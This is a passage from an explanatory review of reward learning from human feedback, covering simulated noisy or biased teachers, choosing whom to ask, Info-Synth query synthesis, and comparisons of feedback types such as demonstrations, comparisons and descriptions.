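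- The undecided teacher calls a tie if the clips are nearly equal.

The last two need a threshold for "poor" and "nearly equal", and this rises as the agent improves:

threshold = 0.1 × agent's average return × clip length/episode length

Suppose an agent averages a reward of 600 per 1,000-step episode. A typical 50-step clip then has a total reward of 30, and the undecided teacher calls a tie if two clips' totals differ by less than 3. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable preferences, uses the same threshold for ties.

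Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with an updated version of the 2017 comparison method on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per setting. Budgets ranged from 500 to 2,000 comparisons for the walking robots and from 10,000 to 20,000 for the arms. PEBBLE did better in most environments, but both methods often did badly with the random and mistaken teachers.

A perfectly reliable answer to an evenly balanced question carries one bit of information. If 10% of answers are wrong, each carries at most 0.53 bits, so even an ideal learner needs nearly twice as many. The number of answers needed from an error-free teacher is therefore likely to be too low an estimate for people. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% error rate when they trained their reward model. When Lee and colleagues tried a similar correction with the teacher that makes mistakes, it helped only a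 little.

On the harder walking task, agents learned more from teachers who skipped questions or called ties than from one who always named the better clip. A forced choice between two nearly equal clips can train the reward model to exaggerate a tiny difference, which a tie avoids.

These teachers are still very different from real people, who may be short-sighted, careless and undecided all at once. There is limited evidence on whether simulated teachers produce the same ranking of learning methods as people do. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study of robot takeovers, only one of several simulated teachers did. In the 2017 robot experiments, the value of a human answer relative to a simulated one varied from task to task, so no single factor can convert a count of simulated answers into a count of human ones.

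### Systematic errors

Random errors average out over many answers, but a consistent bias doesn't. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as planning only a few steps ahead, expecting things to turn out well, or overestimating their control over chance events. The first environments had 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. A program calculated the probability of each reward function from up to 30 steps of observed behaviour.

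If the program models a biased person as rational apart from random errors, the demonstrator's effort could make its estimate of the reward worse than it was at the start. More demonstrations of the same kind might then only increase the probability it assigns to the wrong reward.

But if the program knew the person's bias, it could learn more than it would from a perfectly rational person. With enough data, this happened for at least one strength of every bias except a distorted sense of how large gains and losses are. In a driving example from Chan and colleagues, a rational driver merges the same way whether they prefer a high speed or a low one, so the program can't infer the preference from their behaviour. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to pass on the right, while one who prefers to go slowly merges and stays in lane. Knowing the type of bias, even without its exact strength,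 was enough for the program to do better than it did by assuming random errors.

### Choosing whom to ask

A project may have a choice between a little of an expert's time and a lot of other people's. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* describes each teacher by a reliability factor, β:

P(picks the better option) = 1/(1 + exp(−β · difference in value))

Suppose two options differ in value by 1. An expert with a very high β almost always picks the better one, while someone with a β of 1 picks it 73% of the time. The majority of 21 such answers is right about 99% of the time. If the expert takes two minutes and the others take five seconds each, the 21 answers take 105 seconds in total, slightly less than the expert's single answer. The majority is this accurate only if the errors are independent. Asking one person 21 times doesn't help if they misunderstood the task, and neither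 does asking 21 people who all misunderstood it in the same way.

Errors can even be useful, because their frequency shows how much two options differ in reward. A perfectly reliable teacher always avoids lava, whether the penalty is 20 points or 200. A teacher with a β of 0.01 would avoid it about 55% of the time if the penalty were 20 points and 88% of the time if it were 200. After 100 answers, the two cases would be easy to distinguish. Chan and colleagues proved a similar result for demonstrations, where someone who makes random errors of this kind can be arbitrarily more informative than a perfect planner.

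The agent has to know β for this to work. If it believed that β was 0.1, it would infer a difference of 20 from the 88% and treat the catastrophe as a minor problem. One way to estimate a teacher's β is to include some questions with known answers, which adds queries.

A project can also divide the questions between teachers. Xu and colleagues let a language model label the ones it seemed able to answer and sent others to a stronger judge.

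### Why the most informative question can be the hardest

Once a program has ranked the clear cases, the pairs it still can't rank reliably are often nearly equal in value, which makes them hard for people to rank too. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may also give unreliable answers when two options have too little in common to compare well.

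Their model represents each option as a point and the person's ideal as another point. If a and b are the squared distances of options A and B from the ideal, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z = (b − a)/(σ · √(a² + b²))

The constant σ sets how noisy the answers are. Suppose someone likes a room at 21°C, and a program's best guess is 20°C. The program offers two temperatures, one above its guess and one equally far below. With a σ of 0.3, the model gives these probabilities:

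| Options | Chance of picking the warmer one |
|---|---|
| 19.9°C and 20.1°C | 71% |
| 19°C and 21°C | 97% |
| 10°C and 30°C | 71% |

Under a Bradley-Terry model based on the same squared distances, the last pair would be the easiest. In the new model, the middle pair is best. The program cannot predict the answer, because the options are equally far from its guess, but the person can answer with confidence.

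The method, Info-Synth, constructs such questions directly instead of searching through a list of pairs. It centres the two options on its current estimate and separates them in the direction in which it is most uncertain. It then calculates how far apart they should be. As a rough guide, the distance of each option from the centre is

√(sum of the variances of the estimate)

If the estimate is 20°C with a standard deviation of 1°C, the program offers 19°C and 21°C as options. The options get closer together as the estimate improves.

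The model is probably too optimistic about these later questions. Since the noise depends only on distances from the ideal, someone who likes exactly 21°C would distinguish it from 21.001°C as reliably as from 31°C. Real people can't feel such small differences, so their answers would become less reliable as the program approached their ideal.

Nadagouda and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

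- With artificial users, Info-Synth estimated preferences more accurately than random questions or an earlier method for constructing them. Its advantage over the earlier method appeared when answers were noisier. That method was designed for a different model of how people answer.
- With recorded choices between summaries of Reddit posts, the program could ask only about existing pairs. A version of Info-Synth predicted one user's preferences about as well as a method that evaluated every pair, and it chose its questions much faster. The saving here was in computing time, not in human answers.
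- With a simulated wheeled robot, the program had to find three control settings that kept the robot on a path. Info-Synth had the lowest tracking error in every test, although choosing from a list of candidates sometimes did almost as well.

None of these tests measured whether people find the questions easier. In the robot test, the simulated teacher became more reliable as the difference in tracking error grew, so it didn't reproduce the confusion that the model predicts when options are very different.

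Difficult questions can still be worth asking. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, PEBBLE was given 2,000 questions to teach a four-legged robot to walk. When it selected pairs of clips by uncertainty, the undecided teacher called more ties than with other selection methods, but the robot walked better. A program calls a tie without effort, while a person may study both clips for some time before giving up. But in Tung and colleagues' user study, the method that produced the most informative questions also produced the ones people found easiest to answer.

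### Different kinds of feedback on the same task

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops in a small grid. The reward was a weighted sum of two features, and each answer from an error-free simulated teacher ruled out some of the possible weights. The researchers measured how much of the range of possible weights remained after 1 to 20 randomly chosen queries, averaged over 100 samples.

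Demonstrations left the smallest range of possible weights at every budget. One demonstration ruled out most of the range, because it shows that the chosen action is at least as good as the alternatives in every state along the route. In a grid with four possible moves, a four-step route provides 12 constraints, while a comparison provides one. After about 15 queries, comparisons left a range nearly as small. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off much earlier, since repeated answers tended to rule out the same weights.

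With unlimited data, the order changes. Larian and colleagues proved that comparisons then leave a smaller range than any of the other three. Demonstrations show only that the best route is better than the rest. A complete set of comparisons also ranks the bad routes against each other, so it can show that a route through lava is worse than a long detour even if the teacher would take neither.

The effort needed also depends on which situations the questions cover. The researchers generated 50 grids with lava and tested the learned rewards on ten that they had left out of teaching. When they chose the questions at random, emergency stops led to better behaviour than comparisons. The simulated teacher usually stopped the agent just before it entered the lava, while two random routes rarely differed in how much lava they crossed. When a program with access to the true reward chose the grids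 and questions, the agents did almost perfectly with most kinds of feedback. A real learner lacks this access, so it would probably need more questions.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* reports a larger comparison, with six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. For each kind, a program generated 10,000 items, mostly about clips of up to 50 steps:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
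- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which assign a value to a group of similar states and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

The two kinds of feedback based on descriptions generally led to the best agents, but demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. But a more accurate reward model did not reliably produce a better agent, so learning to predict a teacher's judgements can take a different number of queries than training good behaviour.

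Combining types of feedback had mixed results. Averaging the predictions of all six reward models did as well as the best single type for a running robot called Half-Cheetah, but no better than the average single type for a walking robot. In earlier trials with Half-Cheetah, some pairs of feedback types worked better than either type alone, but no pair that included corrections did.

Here too, the same number of items can take different amounts of effort. At 4 seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take about 11 hours. To give 10,000 demonstrations, a person would have to control a robot with many joints through thousands of short episodes, which may be impossible without special equipment. Descriptions look efficient in the simulation because a program can calculate the average reward of a group of states exactly. A person would have to understand what the states have in common and then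 estimate their average reward.
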